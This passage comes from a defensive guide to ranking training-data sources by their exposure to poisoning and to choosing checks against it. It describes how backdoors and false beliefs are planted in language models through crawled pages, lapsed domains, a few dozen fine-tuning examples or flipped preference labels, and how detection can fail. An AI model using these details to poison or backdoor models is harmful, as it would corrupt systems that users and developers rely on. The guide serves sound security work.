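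The estimate also depends on the type of poison. Some developers have a model rewrite crawled text before training. In a test by Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed gibberish attacks but preserved about two-thirds of planted claims. A team that rewrites its crawl can therefore lower its estimate more for gibberish attacks than for planted claims.

Repeating a source during training helps an attacker who has tampered with it. Developers often give extra weight to sources they consider good, including Wikipedia, and the Dolma software can do this by reading the same files several times. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a paper on a Tamil language model, reports both the number of distinct tokens in each source and the number used in training, including repeats. The model was trained on some of its instruction data three times. An inventory needs both counts, because the number of distinct tokens alone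 understates the influence of a repeated source.

If a team trains on an encyclopedia three times, 84 poisoned articles produce 252 exposures. It is unclear whether those have the same effect as 252 different articles seen once, but it is safer to assume they do. Many developers also add a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning that gives high-quality data more weight. According to *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, nobody knows how that stage affects poisoning.

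### False facts and general damage

A backdoor's trigger may be so rare that nothing in the clean data contradicts what the model learns about it, whereas a false claim about a common disease competes with every accurate article on the subject. For false claims, the useful measure is therefore the attacker's share of the articles on the topic. If an attacker plants 250 false articles about a disease, they make up about 0.25% of the total when the training data has 100,000 other articles on it, but about 45% when it has only 300. This share can be large even when the source is a tiny part of the whole dataset.

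*Layer of Truth* (2025) measures misinformation roughly this way, as the fraction of training statements about a set of facts that are false. There is still little evidence that the share matters more than the number. Zhang, Rando and colleagues planted false beliefs that lasted through later training, but they used only one dose, 0.1%, so their experiment cannot separate the effect of share from that of number.

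Graf and colleagues planted text that favoured one brand over a rival in the training data of a model with 1.3 billion parameters. When this text made up 0.001%, 0.01% and 0.1% of the training tokens, the model's preference for the brand rose by 11.2, 18.7 and 19.0 percentage points respectively, so using a hundred times as much planted text less than doubled the effect. After fine-tuning, only about 2 to 3 points of the increase remained.

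Their results also suggest that the amount of planted text, and not just its share of the training data, may matter for attacks that plant claims. A model with 65 million parameters and a 0.01% share of planted text was trained on about 260,000 planted tokens, while one with 709 million parameters and a 0.001% share was trained on about 280,000. The preference rose by 9.5 points in the first and 11.1 in the second, despite the tenfold difference in share. The comparison is only suggestive because the models differ in size, but it is a reason not to rely on share alone, even for this kind of attack.

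Accurate text in the training data doesn't always outweigh false text. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) trained models on contradictory data and found that they did not filter out a false rule when it was consistent. A source that can supply many false statements that agree with each other should therefore get a higher estimate than one that can add only scattered errors.

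Percentage is a better measure when the attacker wants to make the whole model worse. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, compared models trained on partly corrupted text with matching clean models. The damage, measured as the relative rise in perplexity on clean text, approximately followed a power law:

damage ≈ C × (corrupted share)^a

Both C and a changed with model size and training time, so a team cannot copy the values from one model to another. But the formula means that a very small source can do little general damage, even if it is more than large enough to plant a backdoor.

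### Fine-tuning and preference data

Fine-tuning sources are small, but they teach the model directly how to behave, and less training follows that could undo an attack. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the dataset. Whatever the size of the dataset, GPT-3.5 Turbo learned to switch languages with over 80% success after 50 to 90 poisoned examples, which one worker at a labelling contractor could write.

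The order of the data also mattered. When the poisoned examples came first, training on about 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the backdoor's success rate almost to zero. If a source is used at the very end of training, no clean data follows to weaken a backdoor it introduces.

Larger models may be easier to poison at this stage. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) found that a model with 7 billion parameters needed fewer poisoned examples than one with 1.5 billion. A team's old loss estimates may therefore not hold when it moves to a larger model.

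Draganov, Dur and colleagues found in *Phantom Transfer* (2026) that the poisoned share of the fine-tuning data determined how well a hidden preference took hold, an exception to the rule about the number of poisoned examples.

With preference data, an attacker may only need to reverse some of the choices between answers. *SAFER* (2025) cites earlier studies in which poisoning 0.5% of the preference data planted a backdoor and flipping 0.3% of the labels manipulated a model. In a set of 20,000 comparisons, those shares would be 100 and 60 records. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) reports that PoisonBench, a benchmark for such attacks, found a log-linear relation between the poisoned share and the effect, so small increases in poisoned data could change behaviour disproportionately. These studies measure poisoned data as a share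 of the total, so they don't establish whether a larger preference dataset would be safer.

Even honest raters can have a large influence. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the least consistent raters from existing data in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, the majority verdict on whether a response was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. This suggests that many verdicts depend on which raters are in the pool, and an attacker with several accounts could change that.

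### Losses for the six sources

The team now estimates the loss from a successful attack through each source. The figures below are invented and use arbitrary units. Unlike the exposure scores, they are amounts, so a loss of 200 is twenty times as bad as a loss of 10.

| Source | Loss | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A. Open web crawl | 10 | An attacker could plant many pages, but later training would probably weaken the effect |
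| B. Encyclopedia snapshot | 10 | It has room for a backdoor, but the same later training follows |
| C. Image links from 2021 | 15 | It supplies nearly all the images, so little else would contradict a false one |
| D. Fine-tuning examples | 200 | It teaches the model how to answer, and a few dozen examples might be enough |
| E. User ratings | 60 | It shapes behaviour late in training, but users can only rate answers the model already gives |
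| F. Court opinions | 10 | It supplies most of the legal text, but few users will ask legal questions |

A, B and F have the same loss even though F is far harder to alter. F's strict controls already improve its exposure score, so lowering its loss as well would count the controls twice.

F's loss depends most on how the model is used. If the team sold the same model to law firms, a false precedent could make a client lose a case, and F's loss might be 100 or more with the same data. D's figure is uncertain because the experiments measure how often a planted behaviour appears, not how much harm it does. The true loss could easily be half or double the estimate, but even at half, D's loss would still be the largest of the six.

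## Combining the scores into an order

The team now has four exposure scores and a loss estimate for each of its six sources, and it needs to combine them into a single ranking. It could add the four scores, multiply them, use only the worst one, or estimate each source's expected loss. The choice of method matters most for Source D, the fine-tuning contractor, which ranks fifth under the first three methods and second under the last.

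### Adding, multiplying and taking the worst score

| Source | Provenance | Write access | Rate of change | Integrity record | Sum | Product | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Open web crawl | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 18 | 375 | 5 |
| E. User ratings | 4 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 17 | 300 | 5 |
| C. Image links from 2021 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 14 | 120 | 5 |
| B. Encyclopedia snapshot | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 12 | 64 | 4 |
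| D. Fine-tuning examples | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| F. Court opinions | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

Adding the scores assumes that a point represents the same amount of risk for every attribute and anywhere on the scale. It also lets good provenance offset open write access. For example, a forum might let anyone open an account but have every post signed by the account that wrote it. It scores 1 for provenance and 5 for write access, for a total of 6. A documented dataset by identified workers might score 3 for each and get the same total, even though the forum's signatures don't keep strangers from posting.

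Adding scores can also count one weakness twice. Source A scores 5 for both write access and rate of change, largely because strangers can post on web pages at any time. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, warns that two strongly related factors give an analyst little more information than one.

Multiplying gives the same order here but larger gaps. A's sum is less than three times D's, while its product is more than 60 times D's. Neither ratio is meaningful, because the scores are ranks. Krisper explains that ranks show only which item is higher, so adding or multiplying them has no mathematical basis. The results also depend on how the team numbers its scales. If the scales ran from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5, D's product would be 0 and D would tie with F.

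When the team includes the loss estimates, D's rank depends on whether it adds or multiplies the scores, even though the scores and losses stay the same. If it multiplies each sum by the loss, D comes first, with 7 × 200 = 1,400 against 17 × 60 = 1,020 for E. If it multiplies each product by the loss, D comes fourth, behind E, A and C.

Carmakers using failure mode and effects analysis, a method for finding weak points in a design or process, rated severity, occurrence and detection, then multiplied the three ratings. Quality Digest (2020) reports that the industry's new manual drops the multiplication. Bioprocess Online's *Is It Time To Say Goodbye To FMEA Risk Priority Number (RPN)* describes the replacement, a table that assigns one of three action priorities to each combination of ratings.

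If an attack needs several independent things to go right, its chance of success is the product of their chances. Adding ranks would be equivalent to multiplying those chances if each step on a scale stood for, say, a tenfold change in probability, but nobody has calibrated the four exposure scales that way.

Ranking each source by its worst score requires no arithmetic. It assumes that one weakness is enough for an attacker, which is often reasonable, but it produces ties. A, C and E all score 5, so a team with time to examine only one would have to choose on other grounds. The method also hides partial repairs. If the team identified the author of every page in A, its worst score would still be 5.

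A source whose integrity record is "Not examined" has no fourth score. The team can calculate its sum twice, once with 1 as the missing score and once with 5, and keep both results. A source that scored 2, 4 and 4 on the other attributes would have a sum between 11 and 15.

### Expected loss, with ranges

Multiplying a probability by a loss makes sense because both are quantities, but nobody knows the probabilities well. The invented figures below are the team's guesses at the chance of a successful attack over the life of the model, with a plausible range for each. The losses are the ones the team has already assigned.

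| Source | Chance (range) | Loss | Expected loss (range) | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E. User ratings | 0.25 (0.10–0.50) | 60 | 15 (6–30) | 1–2 |
| D. Fine-tuning examples | 0.03 (0.01–0.09) | 200 | 6 (2–18) | 1–4 |
| A. Open web crawl | 0.30 (0.15–0.50) | 10 | 3 (1.5–5) | 2–4 |
| C. Image links from 2021 | 0.15 (0.05–0.30) | 15 | 2.25 (0.75–4.5) | 2–5 |
| B. Encyclopedia snapshot | 0.10 (0.04–0.14) | 10 | 1 (0.4–1.4) | 4–5 |
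| F. Court opinions | 0.005 (0.001–0.02) | 10 | 0.05 (0.01–0.2) | 6 |

The estimated chances follow the same order as the sums, so the losses cause all the changes in rank. User ratings move from second to first, the contractor rises from fifth to second, and the web crawl falls to third.

D's new position depends on a guess about the chance of an attack through the contractor. If that chance is 0.01 instead of 0.03, D's expected loss drops from 6 to 2 and D falls to fourth, behind A and C. With the other estimates unchanged, D is second whenever the chance is between 0.015 and 0.075. The contractor's clean audits can't narrow the estimate, because they are compatible with tampering in up to 13% of batches.

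A list of ranks would hide all of this, so the team should record the ranges too. They also show which comparisons are fairly safe. For D to outrank E, D's expected loss must be above 6 and E's must be below 18. If every value in each range is equally likely and the two are independent, the chances of those conditions are 75% and 50%. When both hold, each source is equally likely to be the higher one:

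chance that D outranks E = 75% × 50% × 50% ≈ 19%

The same method gives D a 92% chance of outranking A. Krisper recommends this general approach, using a computer to sample values from the ranges many times when there are too many ranges to calculate by hand. The percentages are only as reliable as the ranges, and these ranges treat the losses as certain. If D's loss could be half or double the estimate, its expected loss could be anywhere from 1 to 36.

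Ranking by expected loss also gives a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance equal priority if probability times loss is the same for both. A small company that could not survive a loss of 200 might reasonably put the contractor first. The calculation also assumes that probabilities stay fixed, but attackers may turn to whichever sources the team watches least.

### Risk matrices and their critics

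Many organisations avoid stating probabilities by using a risk matrix, a table that gives each combination of likelihood and severity a rating such as low, medium or high. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, sometimes less than 10%. For other pairs, it gives both hazards the same rating or gives the smaller risk the higher rating.

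Krisper retells one of Cox's examples, which uses a matrix from a US military standard. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills 10 pounds once a week. Both arguably belong in the matrix's most frequent category. A one-ounce spill counts as negligible, so the first leak gets a medium rating. A 10-pound spill counts as marginal or worse, so the second gets a high one. The weekly totals point the other way:

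first leak: 1 ounce × 5 × 24 × 7 = 840 ounces = 52.5 pounds

second leak: 10 pounds × 1 = 10 pounds

A team following the matrix would fix the smaller problem first. Finer frequency categories would correct this case but not every case. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains why. On a chart of probability against impact, points with equal risk lie along a curve, and no grid of straight-sided cells can follow that curve exactly.

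Cox therefore worked out the conditions under which a matrix at least keeps its highest and lowest ratings apart and treats them consistently. A three-by-three matrix with three colours meets these conditions only if the left column and bottom row are green, the top right cell is red and the rest are yellow. Few designers seem to follow such rules. JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine, reports that most of the papers examined in one review had inconsistently coloured matrices.

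Matrices do worst when likely hazards are mild and severe hazards are rare. Suppose likelihood and severity both run from 0 to 1, and for every hazard

likelihood = 0.75 − severity

A two-by-two matrix that splits likelihood and severity at 0.5 rates a hazard low when both values are below 0.5 and medium when only one is above. A hazard with likelihood 0.40 and severity 0.35 has a risk (likelihood times severity) of 0.14 and gets a low rating. One with likelihood 0.10 and severity 0.65 has a risk of only 0.065 but gets a medium rating. Among hazards whose likelihood and severity add up to 0.75, as in these examples, every medium one has a smaller risk than every low one. A random order would be better, and Cox calls matrices "worse than useless" in such cases.

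Data sources can easily follow this pattern, because a careful team puts its strongest controls on its most influential data. Even without a reversal, a matrix loses a lot of information. A matrix that split the six sources at a chance of 0.05 and a loss of 50 would give A, B, C and D the same medium rating, although their estimated expected losses range from 1 to 6.

Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tested Cox's worst case, where frequency and severity are negatively correlated, on 12 infections that blood transfusions can spread. The correlation was −0.81, yet the infections with higher ratings did have higher calculated risks. The matrix ranked infections in the wrong order only when the researchers added made-up ones. Two of these, with risks of 0.21 and 0.5, were rated medium, while a real virus with an estimated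 risk of 10 was rated low. The researchers concluded that people should use matrices to inform decisions but not rely on them alone.

Their test was mild because the real data contained no infections in the highest risk categories. The low category mixed risks that differed by a factor of a thousand, which supports Cox's complaint about lost information.

Julian Talbot (2018), a risk practitioner, argues that risk matrices promote discussion, which is sometimes more useful than the rating itself. In another article, he objects that critics study poorly defined matrices without the information that goes into them. These are good reasons to discuss a matrix, but they don't make the resulting order more accurate. Wolters Kluwer suggests that people could map out possible accidents and check the controls meant to prevent them, instead of debating whether a probability is a 3 or a 4.

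Weather forecasters have done the most to fix the flaws in risk matrices. In *Warnings based on risk matrices*, Taggart and Wilke (2025) define every category with numbers and score the forecasts against what happened. They also use categories such as "moderate or greater", because separate categories can understate a threat. If a service warned the public only when a single category of rain had at least a 10% chance, a forecast of 9% each for moderate, severe and extreme rain would trigger no warning, but a forecast of 11% for moderate rain and no chance of anything worse would. The first forecast is more threatening, since it gives a 27% chance of at least moderate rain.

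Adopting this repair means accepting much of the criticism, because the repair needs explicit probabilities. It also depends on feedback that a team ranking data sources rarely gets. Weather forecasters can measure the rain the next day, but a team may never learn that someone poisoned its data.

### What software security learned from CVSS

Security teams have to sort far more software flaws than they can fix, and they have more evidence about which sorting methods work. The most common method is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10. Its formula combines ratings of how easily an attacker could exploit the flaw and how much damage that would do. Experts ranked the severity of flaws and then created "math to fit", according to slides in Carnegie Mellon University's *Desperately Seeking Severity* (2017).

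Spring, Householder and colleagues (2021), in *Prioritizing Vulnerability Response*, object that the standard's maintainers have not justified this formula formally or empirically. They mainly argue that severity should be only one factor in setting priorities, because a severe flaw may attract no attackers or sit in a system that hardly matters to its owner. TechTarget's *CERT/CC's Art Manion says CVSS scoring needs to be replaced* reports their view that too many organisations use the basic score to measure risk. Experts interviewed by CyberScoop defended CVSS as an imperfect but quick way to grasp how severe a flaw is. Both sides can be right, since a score can be useful for judging severity but poor for deciding what to fix first.

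Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, tested CVSS as such a list. They compared it with the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the chance that someone will exploit a flaw within 30 days. Each system selected 5% of 38,368 flaws published in 2025, using the scores available 30 days after publication. The US agency CISA later added 40 of the flaws to its catalogue of flaws known to have been exploited. EPSS had selected 16 of these and CVSS had selected 5.

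Ties explain part of the result. Of the 1,919 places on the CVSS list, 1,678 went to flaws that shared a score of 9.8, so most of the list depended on the tie-breaking rule, which put the earliest published flaws first. Even the best choice among the tied flaws would have caught only 9. EPSS lost its advantage among flaws from early 2026, where it caught 3 of 11 and CVSS caught 4, though with so few cases a different tie-break could have reversed that order.

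Other comparisons show that rankings depend heavily on the scoring system. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) applied four systems to 600 flaws in Microsoft products and found only five flaws that appeared in all four top-100 lists. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues, 2026) also found strong disagreement among four systems applied to a reconstruction of the Ukrainian power-grid network attacked in 2015. The same person's ratings can vary even within one system. In a follow-up survey for *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023), 68% of 59 CVSS users gave different severity ratings to flaws they had rated before.

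Like CVSS scores, the exposure scores describe conditions that favour an attack but do not predict whether one will happen. They are harder to correct than CVSS scores because there is no catalogue of poisoned data sources to test them against.

### Decision trees

Spring and colleagues propose replacing the score with a decision tree, a short series of questions that ends in an action. They call the method Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), because a company that writes software and one that runs it need different trees. CISA's *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)* page offers a calculator for the agency's own version, which asks four questions:

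1. Is anyone exploiting the flaw, or has anyone published a way to do so?
2. Could an attacker automate the attack?
3. Would the attacker gain partial or total control of the software?
4. How much would an attack harm the organisation's mission and the public's well-being?

The answers lead to one of four labels. "Track" and "Track*" both mean fixing the flaw on the normal schedule, but "Track*" also means monitoring it more closely. "Attend" means fixing it sooner, and "Act" means fixing it as soon as possible.

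The argument for a tree is that numbers help only when data exists and people agree on how to measure. Spring and colleagues think software flaws meet neither condition. They note that CVSS scores are meant to be accurate only to within half a point. They calculate that a flaw scoring 8.9, just under the "critical" line at 9.0, has about a 40% chance of belonging above it. They describe their own trees as hypotheses that still need testing. When Koscinski and colleagues tried CISA's tree, the results depended heavily on the last question, which is about harm. More than half of the flaws landed in the three most urgent groups when harm was set to low or high, but far fewer did when it was set to medium.

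A decision tree for data sources could start by splitting them on whether the harm from a successful attack would score 50 or more and whether a stranger can write to the source.

| Would an attack cost 50 or more? | Can a stranger write? | Action | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Examine now | E |
| Yes | No | Examine next | D |
| No | Yes | Schedule an examination | A, B, C |
| No | No | Review when something changes | F |

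This tree keeps D in second place whether the chance of an attack is 0.01 or 0.03, so it is steadier than ranking by expected loss. But A, B and C tie, and E's loss of 60 is close enough to the cut-off that a revised estimate of 45 would drop E from the top group to the third. With only two yes-or-no questions, the tree is a two-by-two matrix with actions in its cells, so Cox's objection about lost information also applies to it. Adding a third question, whether planted content can reach training without passing a filter or a reviewer, could separate C from A and B.

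### Which sources deserve the most scrutiny

Sources that combine open write access with high influence should come first. User ratings are the clearest case, and example conversations from anonymous volunteers would be another if they are used for fine-tuning. Experiments on preference data provide the evidence for their influence, and they are plainly open in any product that lets the public register. How often people will try to attack these sources, and what an attack would cost, are matters of judgement.

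Small, trusted sets that developers use late in training, such as the contractor's examples, rank second. Experiments show that a few dozen poisoned examples can plant a backdoor at that stage, which supports the high loss estimate. The chance that a worker or an intruder would add them is a guess, and D's rank depends on it. This placement is therefore partly a decision to guard against a large loss even if it is unlikely.

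Lists of links without hashes rank third. Their exposure is better documented than that of any other kind of source, because Carlini and colleagues priced the lapsed domains and counted the downloads. They also looked for actual abuse and found none. In the example, the crawl has a slightly higher expected loss than the links, at 3 against 2.25, but the two ranges overlap almost entirely. This ranking puts the links above the crawl because whoever buys a domain can choose an image and leave it in place, while planted web text has to survive extraction and filtering. That is a judgement, and a team with a strong image filter could reasonably reverse the order.

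Broad crawls come fourth, despite the worst exposure scores. Measurements show that strangers' text reaches the training data, and experiments show that later training weakens most of its effects. It is less certain how much they would weaken in a large commercial model. The crawls' rank also depends on what the model will do. If the team were building an agent that runs commands on its users' computers, it might raise the crawl's loss from 10 to 60. The crawl's expected loss would then be 0.30 × 60 = 18, which would put it ahead of the user ratings.

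## Deciding which checks to buy first

A ranking by expected loss shows a team where it has the most to lose, but not where the next day of work would help most. Some large risks take months to reduce, while a small one may take an afternoon. To choose between checks, the team can compare how much expected loss each would remove for the time it takes:

risk removed per day = expected loss × share of it that the check removes ÷ days of work

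Cox (2012) simulated this choice in *Evaluating and Improving Risk Formulas for Allocating Limited Budgets*. For a given cost, choosing which risks to reduce based on their size alone achieved as little as 60% of the best possible reduction. Choosing them based on risk reduction per unit of cost achieved 98–100%, except at the smallest budgets. These simple simulations assumed that the risks were independent and that reducing one had no effect on the others.

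In *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, Gordon and Loeb (2002) found a related result using a mathematical model of a company protecting its information. In their model, each extra dollar lowers the chance of a breach by less than the dollar before. Under some plausible assumptions about how fast that effect shrinks, the best amount to spend rises with vulnerability and then falls, because extremely vulnerable information can cost too much to protect. This may well be true of a web crawl.

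### Matching checks to weaknesses

A check is worth buying only if it addresses the weakness that gave the source its bad score. For example, hashing a file of user ratings does not stop people from submitting false ratings.

| Weakness | Check | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Files behind a fixed list can change | Compare each file with its original hash, then train only from that stored copy | Tampering that predates the hash |
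| Anyone can edit just before a snapshot | Wait, then apply the editors' corrections | False edits that nobody corrects |
| One person can open many accounts | Verify identities and limit how many ratings an account can submit | Many real people acting together |
| A single worker can submit a bad example | Have a second person approve every example | Examples that look normal, or two workers who collude |
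| Nobody knows who wrote a page | Keep content only if independent sites agree on it | Networks of sites with one hidden owner |
| A supplier is new | Hold its data in quarantine and test it | Poison that the tests cannot recognise |

NSA and its partners recommend the checks for link lists, snapshots and crawls. In their example of cross-site agreement, a developer trusts an image's caption only when the two appear together on many different websites, so an attacker would have to poison many of them. It is hard to establish that the sites are independent, because news sites republish agency stories and a propaganda network can copy one article to dozens of addresses. The rule also discards accurate information that only one site has published.

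For contractors, the guide *Development-time threats* from OWASP, a non-profit software security community, recommends that different people write, review and release the data that shapes a model's behaviour. The Australian Cyber Security Centre describes quarantine as keeping outside data on isolated systems, scanning it automatically, and moving it to internal systems only after it passes.

Adding clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples is a poor use of money against backdoors, though both NSA and OWASP suggest it. The number of poisoned examples usually matters more than their share of the data, and Clarke and colleagues found a case in which clean data made a backdoor work.

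### Spending 32 days

The team now estimates what one check would achieve for each source. The figures are invented, like the expected losses they start from.

| Source | Check | Days | Expected loss removed | Removed per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C. Image links from 2021 | Original hashes | 1 | 90% of 2.25 = 2.0 | 2.0 |
| B. Encyclopedia snapshot | Delay | 1 | 80% of 1 = 0.8 | 0.8 |
| E. User ratings | Identity and rate limits | 20 | 60% of 15 = 9 | 0.45 |
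| D. Fine-tuning examples | Two-person review | 10 | 50% of 6 = 3 | 0.30 |
| A. Open web crawl | Cross-site agreement | 40 | 30% of 3 = 0.9 | 0.02 |

Source F is left out because its expected loss is only 0.05. Source B takes one day of work, though the team may have to wait a month for the corrections.

The team can complete the first four checks in the 32 days available. These remove about 14.8 of the total expected loss of 27.3, leaving about 12.5. If the team checked sources in order of expected loss instead, it would finish E and D in 30 days, run out of time during the crawl, and remove only 12.

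The crawl has the worst exposure scores of the six sources, but its check ranks last by a wide margin. Even a perfect check that took 40 days would remove only 0.075 of expected loss per day of work. If the model were an agent and the crawl's expected loss rose to 18, the crawl would be the riskiest source, but a check that removed 30% of that loss would still rank last, at 0.135 per day.

The order in which to buy checks is therefore less sensitive to uncertain estimates than the ranking of sources. The expected loss from the contractor (D) could be anywhere from 2 to 18, so D could rank anywhere from first to fourth. Even at 2, the contractor review removes 0.1 per day, several times what the crawl check removes at the top of its own range.

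C's first place depends on the estimate that the check takes one day. The list came without hashes, so that estimate assumes that the list's compilers kept some from 2021 and will share them. If the team had to examine the images itself and needed 30 days, the check would remove 0.07 per day and drop to fourth. The estimate also leaves out the loss of many harmless images, which strict matching discards when websites have merely resized them.

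### Where the simple rule fails

Checks are often all or nothing, which explains why Cox's index did worse at small budgets. If the team has only 20 days and follows the list, it runs the checks for C and B, doesn't have enough days left for E, and runs the one for D. These three checks remove about 5.8, but spending all 20 days on E would have removed 9. With so few options, the team can compare every combination that fits in the time it has.

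It should also recalculate after each purchase. After the limits on user ratings are in place, E still has an expected loss of 6, the largest of any source. A second check on E might be worth more than any check on the crawl, but it can remove only part of the remaining 6.

A list also treats each check as independent of the others. *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?* (Cox, 2009) explains that working down a priority list may not give the best set of activities when their uncertain benefits are correlated. For example, the checks on the contractor's workers and on the product's users might rely on the same identity service. If someone fooled that service, both checks would fail, so a cautious team might prefer a slightly less efficient check that doesn't depend on it.

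The index doesn't show when to stop buying either, because it compares days with units of loss. Suppose one unit is worth $10,000 and a day of work costs $1,000. The limits on user ratings then cost $20,000 and remove $90,000 of expected loss. The crawl check costs $40,000 and removes $9,000, so it isn't worth buying even if the team has time for it. Gordon and Loeb's model sets a stricter limit. For two broad classes of assumptions about how spending reduces breaches, the best amount to spend never exceeds 37% of the expected loss, which for the crawl would be $11,100. But the model assumes a company that cares only about average losses, and a company that a single attack could ruin might reasonably spend more.

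### What random reading can find

The table of purchases leaves out the most obvious check, which is to read a random sample of the data. In a large source, a sample has little chance of including any poison:

chance of including at least one = 1 − (1 − share of documents read)^(number of poisoned documents)

Suppose a crawl has 10 million documents, 250 of them poisoned, and the team reads 10,000 chosen at random. That is 0.1% of the crawl, so the chance of reading at least one poisoned document is 1 − 0.999²⁵⁰, or about 22%. At a minute per document, this would take 21 eight-hour days. Raising the chance to 95% would mean reading about 119,000 documents, or roughly 250 days of work.

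The reader also has to recognise the poisoned document. If readers notice one in five poisoned documents, the chance of finding anything in the original sample falls from 22% to about 5%. NSA and its partners warn that some subtle edits look valid to human reviewers but still affect what a model learns. Automated readers can fail too. Draganov and colleagues tested 11 checks on one kind of poisoned data, and none reliably stopped the attack, even when the checker was a model told exactly what to look for.

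Reading a random sample is much more useful for small sources. If a source contains 250 poisoned records, a random 1% of it has a 92% chance of including at least one. That 1% is 100,000 documents in the crawl, but only 100 examples in a contractor's file of 10,000. A few dozen poisoned examples may be enough at the fine-tuning stage, so the team should plan for fewer than 250. If the file contained 50, the team would need to read about 600 examples, or ten hours of work, for a 95% chance of including at least one.

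A team can also improve its odds of finding a poisoned page by narrowing the search. If it had good reason to think that all the poisoned pages were on recently registered domains, and these supplied 1 million of the 10 million documents, reading 10,000 pages from those domains would raise the chance from 22% to 92%.

### Testing a source by its effect on the model

A team can measure what each source does to the model instead of reading the data. Baracaldo and colleagues do this by training a model with and without each group of records that share an origin. Their method requires origin information that an attacker cannot forge and a small set of trusted data on which to compare the two models.

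Testing a whole group of records makes the harm easier to see than testing one record at a time, and it requires far fewer training runs. In one simulation, two of twelve devices were compromised, and 200 of the 1,000 training records were poisoned. The defence needed at least 120 trusted records to do better than no defence. With 280, it came close to the accuracy of a model trained without poisoned records.

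The method can also lower accuracy. In a test with 50 records per device and a tenth of the devices compromised, accuracy was 83.4% with the defence and 85.8% without it. This is probably because the defence removed honest devices, since the researchers warn that false alarms become harmful when each one discards a large group.

They designed a variant for teams with no trusted data, which sets aside half of the untrusted records for testing. A compromised source can then influence its own test. In their illustration, removing the poisoned records from training lowered the measured accuracy from 82% to 78%, because the model disagreed with the poisoned records in the test half. When they also removed that source from the test half, accuracy rose to 93%, which correctly exposed the source. They left a fuller evaluation of this variant to future work.

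Both versions are designed to detect attacks that make the model less accurate overall. A backdoor leaves accuracy on ordinary inputs almost unchanged, so a source that planted one would probably pass. The experiments also included only devices that were entirely honest or entirely dishonest, but a dishonest contractor could supply mostly good examples.

Later researchers replaced the choice between keeping and removing a source with a weight. Konstantinov and Lampert (2019), in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, compare each source with a small trusted set. They measure the largest gap in error that any model of the chosen type could show between the two, and call it the discrepancy. They then choose weights that add up to 1 and make this total as small as possible:

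sum of (weight × discrepancy) + λ × √(sum of (weight² ÷ number of records))

The first term favours sources that resemble the trusted data. The second favours spreading the weight across many records, so that the model doesn't learn from too little data. A large λ weights every source in proportion to its size, while a λ near zero puts all the weight on the source closest to the trusted set. The method beat both training on everything and training on the trusted set alone, for every kind and amount of corruption tested. But a few hundred backdoor examples would hardly change the average error on a source with millions of records, so this method probably misses them as well.

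Tracing an attack after it has succeeded is a separate line of research, which *UTrace* (2024) describes as a complement to other defences. Tracing can show a team which source to remove before retraining, but the model may already have caused harm by then.

### Splitting the training data

Partitioned training limits the effect of a poisoned record without having to detect it. The team divides its data into separate parts, called shards, and trains one model on each. The models then vote on every output. Each record is in only one shard, so a poisoned record can change only one vote.

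The number of votes gives a guarantee. If an attacker takes over one shard that voted for the winning answer, the winner loses a vote and its rival can gain one, which narrows the gap by two. The answer is therefore certain to survive *k* changed records if:

winner's votes − runner-up's votes ≥ 2*k* + 1

In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) extended this idea from simple classifiers to language models, where changing one word affects every word that follows. They split 50,000 fine-tuning examples into 500 shards and trained small models to choose the right software tool for a task. For the median test case, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples to force a different tool call. The ensemble chose the correct tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the same model without fine-tuning.

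They also tested an existing attack on preference data, using 20 shards and altering 10% of the data. Where a single model was most vulnerable, the attack's success rate fell from 48.9% to 5.7%.

Most of the extra computation comes after training. Answering with 500 models in turn on one graphics processor took 150 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model. Running them in parallel would restore the speed but require much more hardware. The guarantee also covers only the data that the team splits. All 500 models started from the same pretrained model, so poison in the pretraining data could affect every vote. Ghitu and Wicker list backdoors with triggers among the open problems.

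Splitting the data by source could make the guarantee stronger. With 500 random shards, a worker who writes 250 bad examples would reach about 200 of them. If the team puts everything from one worker into the same shard, that worker controls only one vote, no matter how many examples they write. With one shard for each of 50 workers and a vote of 40 to 10, the answer would stay the same even if 14 workers were dishonest. *The poison of dimensionality* (2024) recommends a related approach called source-based learning, which keeps each source's data separate but trains a single model. It combines the adjustments calculated from each source using a rule that limits the influence of extreme ones, so the team doesn't have to run hundreds of models.

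Neither approach suits the team's six sources as they stand. A model trained only on court opinions could not usefully vote against one trained only on image captions. Splitting makes more sense within a source whose contributors all do the same job, such as D or E.

### Dropping a source

Removing a source eliminates the risk of future attacks through it and takes almost no time. It is the better choice when the source adds less to the model than it would cost to keep:

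keep the source if its value > cost of checking it + expected loss that remains

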